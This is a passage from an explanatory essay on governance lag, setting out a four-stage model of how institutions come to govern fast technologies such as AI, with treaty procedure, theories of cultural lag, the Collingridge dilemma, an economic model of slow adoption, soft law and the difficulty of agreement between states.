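# Why institutions lag behind fast technologies, and how long each stage of governance takes

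## The argument and its four stages

Governance lag is the time between a technology or its risk becoming known and the start of a working rule or institution that deals with it. The broader claim that technology changes faster than law and oversight is called the pacing problem. A more specific argument concerns transformative technologies, which remake economies and the balance of power as the steam engine or the atomic bomb did. It holds that governing such a technology requires a series of steps that may take longer than the time available.

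The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), gave a bare version of it for artificial intelligence (AI). Nobody knows when AI will match human experts at nearly every mental task, he wrote, while legislation, regulatory bodies and treaties need "many years, if not decades". Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), put the same worry in terms of the US Congress. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, and he expects AI to go from a toy to something like a nation of geniuses in the several years that Congress can take to act. Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

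1. Governing a transformative technology takes four stages: understanding the risk, making policy, designing institutions and creating them.
2. Each stage needs the result of the one before.
3. Each stage takes years, and stages that need agreement between states take longest.
4. A fast technology can reach the point of grave or irreversible effects in fewer years than the stages add up to.
5. So a fast technology can arrive before the institutions that should govern it.

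### What each stage is, and how to date it

Understanding the risk means working out what harm the technology could do and how. Policy is a decision about what to require, allow or forbid, and it can come before any body exists to apply it. Institutional design sets out a body's powers, members, voting rules and funding, along with verification, the means of checking compliance with the rules. Institution creation is the stage in which governments agree to the design, establish the body in law, fund it, staff it and start its work.

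Other scholars divide the process similarly. The political scientist Oran Young's *Creating Regimes* splits the making of international arrangements into agenda formation, negotiation and operationalization. Maas's *Advanced AI Governance* (2023) sorts research on governing AI into work that clarifies the problem, identifies options, or prescribes policies and institutions. The four-stage version differs mainly in separating the decision from the design of the body, which matters because governments often make the decision long before they settle the design.

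Comparing nuclear energy with, say, refrigerants requires the same marks for both.

| Stage | Starts with | Ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the risk | First public demonstration of the technology | First credible warning |
| Making policy | First credible warning | First binding policy decision |
| Designing institutions | First binding policy decision | First full institutional blueprint |
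| Creating institutions | First full institutional blueprint | First real operation, with legal founding as a separate date on the way |

A warning counts as credible when people with relevant expertise publish it and describe how the harm would come about. Research continues afterwards, so the date marks only when officials had something to act on. A policy decision counts as binding when it commits the authority that takes it, which rules out speeches and statements of principle. A full blueprint covers powers, membership, voting, funding and verification in one document. Legal founding is the day the statute or treaty takes effect. Real operation begins when the body first does the job it exists for, such as carrying out an inspection, issuing a licence or imposing a penalty, rather than when it first meets.

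Founding and operation need separate dates because a body may start operating long after it is founded, or never. Levy, Young and Zürn (1995), in *The Study of International Regimes*, distinguished "classic" regimes, whose explicit rules states mostly follow, from "dead letter" regimes, which are little more than rules on paper. They cited the truces of the Bosnian war as explicit rules that may not deserve to be called a regime. A body that does operate can still begin by covering only a small part of the problem. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, at first applied its safeguards only to research reactors and small power reactors. Each case therefore also needs a record of how much of the problem the body covered when it began operating.

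### The life of a treaty

International institutions usually carry out the last two stages through a treaty. Governments first agree on a mandate to negotiate on a subject, often in a body such as the UN General Assembly. Negotiators then draft a text, and adoption fixes its form and content. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a conference adopts a treaty by a two-thirds vote of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule, while an international organisation usually adopts one by resolution.

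Adopting a treaty does not oblige any state to carry it out. States sign it next, but if the treaty requires ratification, a state that signs has not yet consented to be bound. Its signature expresses a willingness to continue and obliges it to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, as the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains. The state consents by ratifying the treaty, often after a vote in its national parliament. States that stayed out of the early rounds can join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. The treaty enters into force, and so binds its parties, once the conditions in its text are met, typically a minimum number of ratifications.

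Even uncontroversial treaties can take a long time to enter into force. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies these rules, dates from 1969 and entered into force on 27 January 1980. A related 1986 convention, on treaties with international organisations, had still not entered into force when the United Nations compiled the guide.

Negotiators can first conclude a framework convention, which sets general aims and establishes a forum, and add specific duties later in separate treaties called protocols. According to the guide, this makes treaty-making simpler and faster.

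Lawyers often use "charter" for a treaty that founds an organisation. An international organisation is a body that states set up, with its own organs, staff and budget. Levy and colleagues distinguish it from a regime, which consists of the agreed rules and practices themselves; a regime can lack a secretariat, and an organisation can have offices but no effective rules. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a survey by Maas and Villalobos that found seven models for an international AI body in the literature, including building scientific consensus, coordinating policy and enforcing standards. The same paper rates the verification work of the IAEA and its chemical-weapons counterpart as indispensable but notes that enforcement gets hard when great powers are at odds. Inspectors can find a violation, but punishing it generally requires member states to act.

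Some international bodies can be founded without a treaty, which bears on the third premise. Robert Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek translation of an essay from Foreign Affairs, sees little hope at present of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI, and proposes an international standards body instead. According to a summary of the plan by the Bulgarian news site Actualno, *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a summit declaration could found the body and governments could build it in months. Trager's precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries launched by declaration in 1989 and which grades governments on their money-laundering controls. Banks avoid the countries on its lists, and about 200 jurisdictions now apply its standards. But a new body must still write its standards,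 assess countries against them and attach consequences to poor grades after it is founded, so its speed should be judged by the date it first really operates.

### A worked example

Suppose that in 2000 chemists demonstrate "rainseed", a powder that makes passing clouds drop their water. Farmers can buy it from 2006. In 2008 hydrologists publish evidence that spraying in one country dries out the next country downwind, and in 2011 a drought follows as they described. Three neighbouring governments ban spraying near their borders in 2012. A complete draft treaty for a joint inspectorate exists by 2014. Diplomats adopt the treaty in 2016, it enters into force in 2019, and inspectors visit their first airfield in 2021.

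Under the dating rules, understanding took eight years, policy four, design two and creation seven, for a total of 21 years. The last two years of creation were the gap between legal founding and the start of real work. Other dating rules would give different totals for the same history.

| Count starts at | Year | Years to first inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Public demonstration | 2000 | 21 |
| First sale | 2006 | 15 |
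| First credible warning | 2008 | 13 |
| First disaster | 2011 | 10 |

The definition of governance lag allows a count from either the technology or its risk, so a figure for the lag means little without its start and end points. Using correct dates, a critic of slow government will start the count in 2000, while a diplomat who is proud of the treaty can count eight years from the drought to entry into force.

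### Three claims in one

People who make the four-stage argument tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that institutions usually arrive late, after the technology is in wide use or has done serious harm. Institutions that were already working before either point would be evidence against this. Because the claim is about what usually happens, refuting it would take many such cases, from a sample that was not chosen to disprove it.

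The argument also assumes that the stages must come in order. Institutions that worked despite being designed before the risk was clear, or created before the policy was settled, would count against this. In the rainseed case, lawyers might have drafted the inspectorate in 2009, while hydrologists were still arguing. Measured from the 2012 decision, the design stage would then last minus three years, and if creation still took seven years from that decision, inspections would begin in 2019. The critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, sets the shortest possible total. If the four stages last *d*₁ to *d*₄ years and each depends on the one before, the total is *d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃ + *d*₄. If design can run alongside the first two, the total drops to *d*₄ plus the larger of *d*₁ + *d*₂ and *d*₃.

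Bengio answers the strict version of the ordering claim in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), where an imagined sceptic asks whether anyone could have worked out airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers. Bengio grants the difficulty but cites proposals made in the 1910s for controlling atomic power, and a global regime for biological agents that does not depend on knowing the exact pathogen. He adds that licensing, audits, monitoring and reporting duties suit almost any dangerous technology. Young (1982) also supports this answer, since it found that international regimes develop by three routes, which produce spontaneous, negotiated and imposed orders. A spontaneous order has no blueprint, so the third stage drops out at least for that route.

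Still, taking the stages out of order has drawbacks. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought early legislation would probably impose pointless duties and miss the real sources of risk, so the company backed disclosure rules first. This is the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to steer while its harms are unknown but hard to steer by the time they are clear. So the stages probably don't strictly have to happen in order. It is harder to tell how much worse a government's rules are when it designs them early, but cases can help.

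The remaining claim is that the total exceeds the time available, or *D* > *T*, where *D* is the length of the critical path and *T* is the time until the effects become too grave or too entrenched to undo. Past cases provide values of *D*, but *T* for an unfinished technology is always a forecast. Evidence against the claim would include a case where governments built an institution adequate to the risk in less than *T*, or good grounds for thinking *T* is long. If *D* is a typical figure rather than a minimum, it supports only a prediction. For example, the claim that treaties usually take a decade supports predicting that a new one will come too late, but it does not show that a faster one is impossible.

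The argument applies only to technologies for which a late rule is no longer of much use, because lateness alone does not show that institutions fall short. Seat-belt laws came decades after the motor car, and many people died because of the delay, but nothing stopped legislators from acting when they finally did.

### Not knowing and not agreeing

Delay has two causes. People may not know enough about the risk to choose a sensible rule, or they may know enough but be unable to agree because their interests clash, they do not trust each other, or they value different things. Amodei makes this distinction in passing when he writes that uncertainty about AI's effects made good policy hard to design "even if there had been the will to act". Watney applies it to AI policy in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* (2026), arguing that some disputes are conflicts of values that no benchmark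 can settle, while many others are really disagreements about what will happen.

The two kinds of delay also have different remedies. Research shortens the first but may do nothing for the second. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) uses climate change as a warning, because action remains difficult despite a fairly clear scientific consensus. Chesterman, a lawyer at the National University of Singapore, holds that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) says much the same of rapid progress on AI governance. It cites risks that experts had long understood but that became governable only when a visible failure broke the political resistance. If this is the usual pattern, much of what looks like slow learning is political deadlock.

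Distrust can produce stalemate even between parties who see the same danger. *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI* (Lee, 2026) describes the two countries as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where both would gain from restraint but each does better by pressing on whatever the other does. Other cases have mixed causes. According to *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* (Goldberg, 2026), governments may accept that AI carries risks and still differ sharply over what those risks are, especially between rich and poor countries. Better evidence would close some of that gap, but some of it reflects differences in what each country stands to lose.

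A rough test for past cases is to find the date by which the main parties had publicly accepted the risk. If the three rainseed governments accepted the hydrologists' finding in 2010, ignorance cannot explain the eleven years that followed. Disagreement does not explain all of them either, because even governments that agree need time to draft a treaty and train inspectors. The test can also mislead, because a government with an interest in delay can pretend to doubt the risk.

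### Why AI has made the question pressing

Amodei writes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in July 2026 that AI was advancing faster than governments could measure or regulate it (Stanciuc 2026, *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules*). AI could also speed up research in general. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine a century of invention happening in ten years while political institutions keep to their old schedules.

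During 2026 the people building the technology began to treat *T* as something they could change. After a breach of the model repository Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to harden (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). By September Amodei had called for developers to slow work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, until safety work and independent oversight caught up. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help work out the details (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, 2026).

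A slowdown that rivals can trust needs rules, a body to apply them and some means of verification, so it must go through the same four stages as other governance. It gives other institutions time to develop only if governments can set it up faster than they can set up those institutions. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies seem to have had this in mind in July 2026, when they signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

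## Theories of why law and institutions trail technology

Asking developers to slow down makes sense only if governments cannot simply speed up. For about a century, scholars have tried to explain why governments adjust slowly to new technology. Some blame habit and political conflict, others the difficulty of foreseeing harm, and others the speed of invention.

### Cultural lag

The American sociologist William Ogburn set out the oldest of these explanations in 1922. He separated material culture, such as houses, factories and machines, from "adaptive culture", the customs, laws and forms of government through which people adjust to their material surroundings. Inventions usually change material culture first, and adaptive culture catches up years later. Ogburn called this delay cultural lag. During the lag, people live under rules made for older conditions. The encyclopedia entry *Cultural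 Lag* gives Ogburn's classic example of the car, which could go much faster than earlier traffic long before road builders adapted to it.

Ogburn tested the idea most fully on industrial accidents in the United States. When workers used hand tools, accidents were few, and an injured worker could sue whoever was at fault. Machinery caused many more accidents, while judges accepted new defences for employers, such as that a fellow worker had caused the injury. Ogburn applied the 1913 death rate to the 1870 workforce and estimated that about 3,500 men died in industrial work in 1870. States eventually adopted workmen's compensation, which pays injured workers according to the injury and without a lawsuit. Ogburn judged that the country had needed it since some point between 1850 and 1870, but most industrial states did not have it until about 1915, a delay of roughly half a century.

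Ignorance explains little of that half-century delay, because Germany already had such a scheme in 1884. Ogburn pointed to other obstacles. Most state legislatures met only every two years, often for short sessions. Workers suffered the accidents, but society as a whole had to pass the law, and the cost of such reforms tended to fall on richer people who gained nothing from them. People also grew attached to old institutions and defended them for their own sake. In the four-stage argument, the delay was mostly a failure to agree.

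Lags are hard to date under Ogburn's theory. He had no accident statistics for 1870 and had to work backwards from later ones. He also conceded that once somebody thinks of a better arrangement, the existing one starts to look late. Any measured lag therefore depends partly on a judgement about when people should have acted. Ogburn also didn't think that technology always changes first. He cited India in the early years of Buddhism as a case where religion drove change in the rest of culture.

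### Too early to know, too late to change

The Collingridge dilemma concerns technologies whose harms nobody can identify before the technology becomes hard to change. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed the car's design, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time those harms were obvious, other technologies had come to depend on the car, so changing it meant changing them too. Collingridge called this entrenchment.

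Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that many writers cite the dilemma and stop there. Collingridge went on to propose that, since forecasts fail, people should prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and repair the damage at little expense. This means keeping several technical options alive, avoiding large sunk costs, moving in small steps and choosing many small units over a few huge ones. Long lead times, heavy capital needs and dependence on special infrastructure are warning signs. Collingridge found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

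Croy, a philosopher, objects that correctability costs money and that someone must decide how much of it to buy. In 1908 nobody knew enough to foresee exhaust fumes or to price a system for monitoring them. Collingridge answered that one can judge a system's flexibility by examining the system, without predicting how it will fare in the world. That may be so, but it does not show that the flexibility is worth its price, especially when a problem is urgent. Croy more modestly advises making sure that some of the options under development are correctable. Croy also thinks that Collingridge exaggerated our ignorance, since people in 1990 could foresee the effects of electric cars far better than anyone in 1908 could foresee those of the petrol car.

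The record of regulation supports Croy on this. *Social Control of Technological Risks* (UCLA Law Review) tests the dilemma against about forty years of managing environmental and safety risks and finds it real but rarely insurmountable. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new factory process, for example, still emits known pollutants. Regulators of car exhaust started late but caught up. Airlines have an excellent safety record partly because a limited number of competent organisations run standardised systems with several layers of protection.

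Harm has been harder to control when its cause is newly discovered, when it depends on how people respond to the technology, or when the technology is a broad, loosely defined capability. General-purpose AI has much in common with the last group. According to the article, even in the successful cases, catching up late is good enough only if the damage does not involve sudden collapse or irreversible change. The article also describes a political problem from research on fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how many fish are safe to catch and the industry presses for the most optimistic estimate. In such cases, people who benefit from delay can use the uncertainty to argue for it, so uncertainty and disagreement reinforce each other.

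### The pacing problem

Collingridge's dilemma would arise even under a fast and competent government. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) argues that government is also becoming slower while technology speeds up. It cites exponential growth in computing power and similar gains in reading and writing DNA. Legislatures, meanwhile, are often gridlocked. American agencies must usually publish a draft rule, take public comments and then defend the result in court, sometimes through several rounds. Lawyers call the result ossification. Courts are slow too, and they mostly deal with disputes after the fact.

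Law lags partly because legislators write some statutes around what is known at the time. The US Congress, for example, tied the duties of polluted areas to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for a change in the standard, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically.

The two trends multiply. In a hypothetical case where a technology doubles in capability every two years, a rule that takes six years to make will apply to a technology eight times as capable as the one its drafters studied. If rule-making slows to eight years, the technology will be sixteen times as capable. But capability is only a rough guide to how outdated a rule is. A speed limit does not need rewriting each time engines improve, though a rule that names a particular kind of engine might.

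In their book, Marchant and colleagues therefore look beyond faster legislation to laws that expire on a set date, compulsory reviews, specialised courts and rules that state broad principles instead of detailed requirements. None of these is certain to work, since legislators often renew expiring rules without rethinking them, and broad principles can turn into detailed rules over time. Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, told ASU News in *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* that regulators should avoid writing twenty-year statutes for a technology they do not yet understand, because such statutes would be obsolete in six months.

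### A century in a decade

If AI begins to do research, the technological side of this mismatch could accelerate far beyond anything in the historical record. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this "century in a decade" by imagining that the discoveries, inventions and political ideas of 1925 to 2025 had all arrived in the ten years after 1925.

In this compressed timeline, scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and the first atomic bomb is tested about 200 days later, in early 1927. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, starts in October 1926, and the United States bombs Hiroshima three months later. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis, the 1962 standoff that brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, comes in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer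 the Soviet ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a quite different and much riskier course.

In this first version, institutions speed up too, so the United Nations, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all form in under eight months. If every process ran ten times faster, including human thought, history would take the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse instead expect "asymmetric acceleration", in which technology speeds up but human thought, conversation and learning mostly do not, and neither do elections or parliamentary calendars. Relative to technology, everything that does not speed up becomes slower. They compare this to living through the technological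 change of the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of normal waking time.

Suppose technology speeds up by a factor *k* and institutions by a factor *m*. A governance process that used to take *D* years now takes *D*/*m* years, during which technology advances as much as it once did in *Dk*/*m* years. If *k* is 10 and institutions do not speed up, a seven-year process spans seventy years of progress at the old rate. If AI tools let officials work twice as fast, the process still spans thirty-five years of progress.

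The outcome therefore depends on how far *m* can rise. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the COVID-19 vaccines as a warning. The US regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its final trial results, possibly in part because the agency must give 15 days' public notice of such meetings. But a government can shorten a notice period when it has to. It is harder to shorten the trial and error by which institutions have learned over human lifetimes. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that advanced AI advisers could help significantly, but that human brains and institutional schedules would still limit the pace.

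They also expect the acceleration to be uneven, with the greatest gains in fields such as mathematics and computer science and smaller ones where research needs slow or expensive experiments, as in drug development. Governments would therefore have more time to prepare for some dangers than for others. The tenfold figure is an assumption about how much AI will speed up research, and other forecasters expect AI to spread much more slowly.

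### When slow adoption pays

People can also close the gap by adopting a new technology more slowly until they understand it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models when the delay is worth the lost benefits, a question economists had seldom asked.

Their economy has many sectors, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may or may not have a disaster in store. If a disaster strikes, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, and some of them cannot switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one is mildly good news. An ideal planner switches a sector to the new technology once

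α*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > μλη [ *Q*ₒ/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (δ − α)*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ) ]

where

- *Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, and *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ the rates at which they improve
- α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, and δ how much damage it would do there after a disaster
- μ is the current belief that a disaster will ever come, and λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so
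- η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back
- ρ is the rate at which people discount the future.

The left side is the immediate gain from switching. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck with a harmful technology, which consists of the old output permanently lost plus the lasting excess of damage over benefit. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the planner allows more sectors to adopt the technology, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption starts slowly and usually speeds up later.

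Surprisingly, when potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly after an initial period. Its power to do harm grows with its quality, so getting stuck with it does more damage. The benefits also grow so quickly that a short wait gives up only a small share of them. In the formula, a higher *g*ₙ shrinks ρ − *g*ₙ, which increases the damage term.

Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which a new technology has a 20% initial chance of leading to a disaster, the disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and a sector that adopts the technology has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60. Under their learning rule, the estimated chance of disaster falls from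 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40.

These results depend on several assumptions:

- **Harm can be irreversible.** If every sector could switch back, η would be zero, the right side would vanish and the planner would adopt the new technology as soon as it was better.
- **The damage is large and grows with capability.** Where damage would be smaller than the technology's output, gradual adoption is still best, but faster improvement then favours more adoption.
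- **Time teaches, whether or not anyone uses the technology.** If people learn about harm mainly through use, waiting teaches them little and early trials become valuable.
- **People are neutral about risk.** The planner weighs an uncertain loss only by its average size, although aversion to risk can greatly change the trade-off between growth and disaster.
- **Nobody can prevent misuse.** Acemoglu and Lensman accept that if regulation could do so, faster adoption might be best.

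The assumption about learning is probably the weakest for AI. Laboratory tests can reveal some dangers before release, but others depend on how millions of people use a system. The years in the example also depend heavily on the chosen numbers, so they illustrate the mechanism but are not a forecast for AI.

In the model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too early because other people bear part of the damage. A use tax that varies by sector can correct this. A regulatory sandbox is a cruder tool that lets low-risk sectors adopt freely and makes high-risk ones wait until a set date. Both require the regulator to know something about the damage, and developers who disagree with regulators have little incentive to report honestly what they know. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) finds that, under those conditions, a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard cap on experimentation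 holds up in the worst case.

The model's most important simplification for governance lag is that the planner acts instantly, without having to pass laws or train inspectors. The model therefore shows why waiting to understand a risk can be worthwhile, but leaves out the years needed for policy, design and creation. Including those years would strengthen the case for waiting when the finished institution would make the technology safer.

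### Does the law really lag?

The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses doubts that most new devices leave the law behind. Bennett Moses (2003) writes in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that people who say law cannot keep up rarely define what keeping up would mean. Existing law already applies to everything people do, so killing someone with a newly invented gadget is still murder, and a new model of car is subject to the ordinary rules for cars. Problems arise in narrower situations, such as when nobody can tell how an old rule applies to a new activity, or when the rule has effects lawmakers never intended. Bennett Moses (2007) adds in *Recurring Dilemmas* that solving such problems takes institutions able to deal with them as well as laws drafted in technology-neutral language.

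The legal scholar Joshua Fairfield argues in *Runaway Technology* that law can keep up because it is itself a social technology, one for regulating behaviour as circumstances change. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that law should not try to chase technology. Dickinson writes that inventions from the printing press to ChatGPT have provoked wonder, then fear, then brittle laws that protect established companies. Since forecasts are unreliable, Dickinson would rely on the general tools of the common law, which judges develop case by case.

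Ogburn's accident study fits poorly with this view because it shows that a legal system can have a rule for a harm and still fail most of the people who suffer it. The common law of negligence covered factory injuries throughout the half-century of lag, but it handled them badly. Even after New York had reformed its rules on employers' liability, insurers there paid in only about one of every eight injury cases reported to them. Lawsuits for damages also come after the injury, which is tolerable when a car is faulty but too late in a catastrophe. Dickinson's warning is more persuasive where harms are modest and reversible, because a bad early law may then do more damage than a few years without one.

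Critics also object that theories of lag treat technology as if it developed by itself and society could only react. Kaminski (2022), in *Technological “Disruption” of the Law's Imagined Scene*, argues that the way people use a device often upsets the law by changing the setting that lawmakers had in mind. Critics accused Collingridge of separating technology from society. The reply, which Genus and Stirling quote, was that the story of technology obviously includes its social and institutional side. Governments and companies do steer invention. The internet, for example, grew out of computer networks that the US military paid for in the 1960s.

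If people set the pace, then *T*, the time available, is partly a matter of policy, as calls for an AI slowdown assume. But Collingridge thought that competition between companies or countries narrows the options each will consider, so the pace may still be beyond the control of any one of them.

Defenders of slow law also say that some delay is useful because legislators who wait can learn what the harms are. That is often true, but in the Acemoglu and Lensman model, waiting helps because the technology's spread is delayed too. When legislators wait while companies adopt at full speed, society still learns, but more and more of the economy is exposed if the technology turns out to be harmful. A long delay before regulating rainseed would have been harmless if farmers had sprayed only a few test fields in the meantime.

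### Soft law

One proposed remedy is to start with soft law instead of legislation. Soft law consists of guidelines, codes of conduct, private standards and similar measures that create expectations but that courts cannot directly enforce. Marchant argues for it in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI* (2021). Soft law is quick to write and easy to revise, it can apply across borders, and measures that fail can be dropped. Marchant recalls people insisting around 2006 that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, yet in 2021 the United States still had no law specific to it. By Bennett Moses's reasoning, the absence of such a law is a failure only if general laws on chemicals and product safety left a gap.

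Of the four stages, soft law can combine policy and design in a single document and skip legal founding. It can still carry indirect penalties. Leading journals refuse papers on stem cells unless the researchers show that they followed agreed standards, and scientists need to publish. The Financial Action Task Force's grades work in a similar way. Governments themselves set up many soft-law programmes, and more than a dozen governments have issued guidelines for self-driving vehicles. Companies may comply to avoid stricter regulation. Soft law can also gain force later, when courts hold companies liable for ignoring an established standard or insurers refuse to cover them.

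Soft law's weakness is enforcement. Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring they delivered what they promised. Marchant accepts that AI is a hard case because its systems are opaque and few outsiders understand them well enough to help write the rules. Companies readily follow guidelines that make their products compatible or protect their reputation, but following some AI guidelines means giving up profit, for instance by not manipulating users. A scientific journal can reject a stem-cell paper that breaks guidelines, but few comparable gatekeepers can keep an AI company's products from its customers unless governments, insurers or large buyers take on that role.

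## Why agreements between states take so long

A treaty binds only the governments that consent to it, whereas a parliament can impose a law on companies that object. A treaty's supporters must therefore win over reluctant governments or go ahead without them, which may achieve little if the reluctant governments control the technology.

### The least enthusiastic party

Most international bodies also seek every member's agreement when they adopt new rules. In *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, Hovi and Sprinz report that unanimity or consensus was the formal rule in 47% of cases in a database of environmental regimes, but members followed one or the other in practice in 79%. Unanimity means every member votes in favour, while consensus usually means nobody formally objects. Governments seem to avoid voting even where a treaty allows it, probably because an outvoted state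 can delay complying or leave.

Some international bodies decide by majority vote. The Council of the European Union decides most matters by a weighted majority, and the International Whaling Commission can amend its catch rules with three-quarters of the votes cast. But their members first had to agree, in a founding treaty, to accept decisions they might oppose. Majority voting can therefore speed up decisions in an existing body, but it does little to speed up the creation of a new one. *Unanimity or standing aside* (2023) proposes keeping consensus but having the chairs of UN climate talks invite unhappy governments to stand aside, so that a decision can pass without their active support. A government with strong enough objections could still refuse and block the decision.

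The political scientist Arild Underdal argued in 1980 that when an agreement needs every significant party, joint action will go no further than the least enthusiastic party accepts. He called this the law of the least ambitious programme. He assumed that governments weigh the consequences of each option and that each cares only about its own gains. If five countries share a fishery and want to cut the catch by 50%, 40%, 40%, 30% and 5%, the treaty will require a 5% cut. Underdal later limited the law to parties whose participation is indispensable. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, entered into force even though the United States had rejected it.

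Underdal's law also implies that more ambitious agreements take longer. The fishing countries could sign a 5% treaty quickly, or spend years persuading, paying or isolating the country that wants no more than that. European governments took the slower route in the 1980s over pollution from large combustion plants. Britain was the most reluctant, and the others compensated its allies one by one until Britain stood alone and gave way. In talks on catalytic converters, several countries held out over small cars, and governments reached an ambitious rule only after majority voting replaced unanimity.

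Hovi and Sprinz also point out that unanimity protects whatever is already in place, even if that is the ambitious option. When the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990, any of its five permanent members could have vetoed them, and afterwards any of the five could veto lifting them. The order of voting matters too. Suppose an ambitious government prefers a strict reform and a cautious one prefers a mild reform, but both would rather have either than none. If the strict reform comes up first, the cautious government can veto it, knowing that the other will then accept the mild one. If the mild reform comes up first, the ambitious government can veto it to get the strict one.

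### Deals that must also pass at home

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for anyone whose agreement is necessary for a change. Adding one never makes change easier. Even small chances of refusal add up. If ten governments each have an independent 90% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all ten accept is only about 35%. Real governments influence each other, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

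Each government has veto players at home. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and with legislators, ministries and interest groups at another. Putnam calls the set of agreements that would pass at home a country's win-set. A deal is possible only if the win-sets overlap. Since all sides must approve the same text, an amendment in one parliament reopens the talks for everyone.

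The US Constitution makes the American win-set unusually small, because a treaty needs two-thirds of the senators voting. With all 100 present, 34 can block it. This can help American negotiators, who warned during the Panama Canal talks that any treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. But if both sides' win-sets shrink too far, no agreement is possible. A small win-set also makes other governments doubt American promises. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, US negotiators agreed to abolish a method of valuing imports that foreign exporters disliked, but Congress refused to abolish it. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, since the negotiators meant to keep their word but could not. Governments can remove some of this delay by changing their own procedures, as Congress did when it later guaranteed trade deals a straight yes-or-no vote.

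The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, is an extreme case. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. The drafters wanted to ensure that the important states took part, but this rule lets any one of them block the treaty for everyone. According to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*, 178 states had ratified by November 2025, but nine of the 44 had not. The United States was the first country to sign, but its Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. States that stay out often blame a rival that has also stayed out, according to Wikipedia's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.

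Domestic politics can also help states reach an agreement. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to free its oil prices. In both countries a faction in government already wanted the policy but was losing the argument at home, and foreign pressure helped it win. Putnam also argues that more possible deals can win approval at home when people expect to suffer without an agreement. That is one reason a crisis can speed up talks, although publicity can draw in groups that would rather have no deal.

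### Why states hold out

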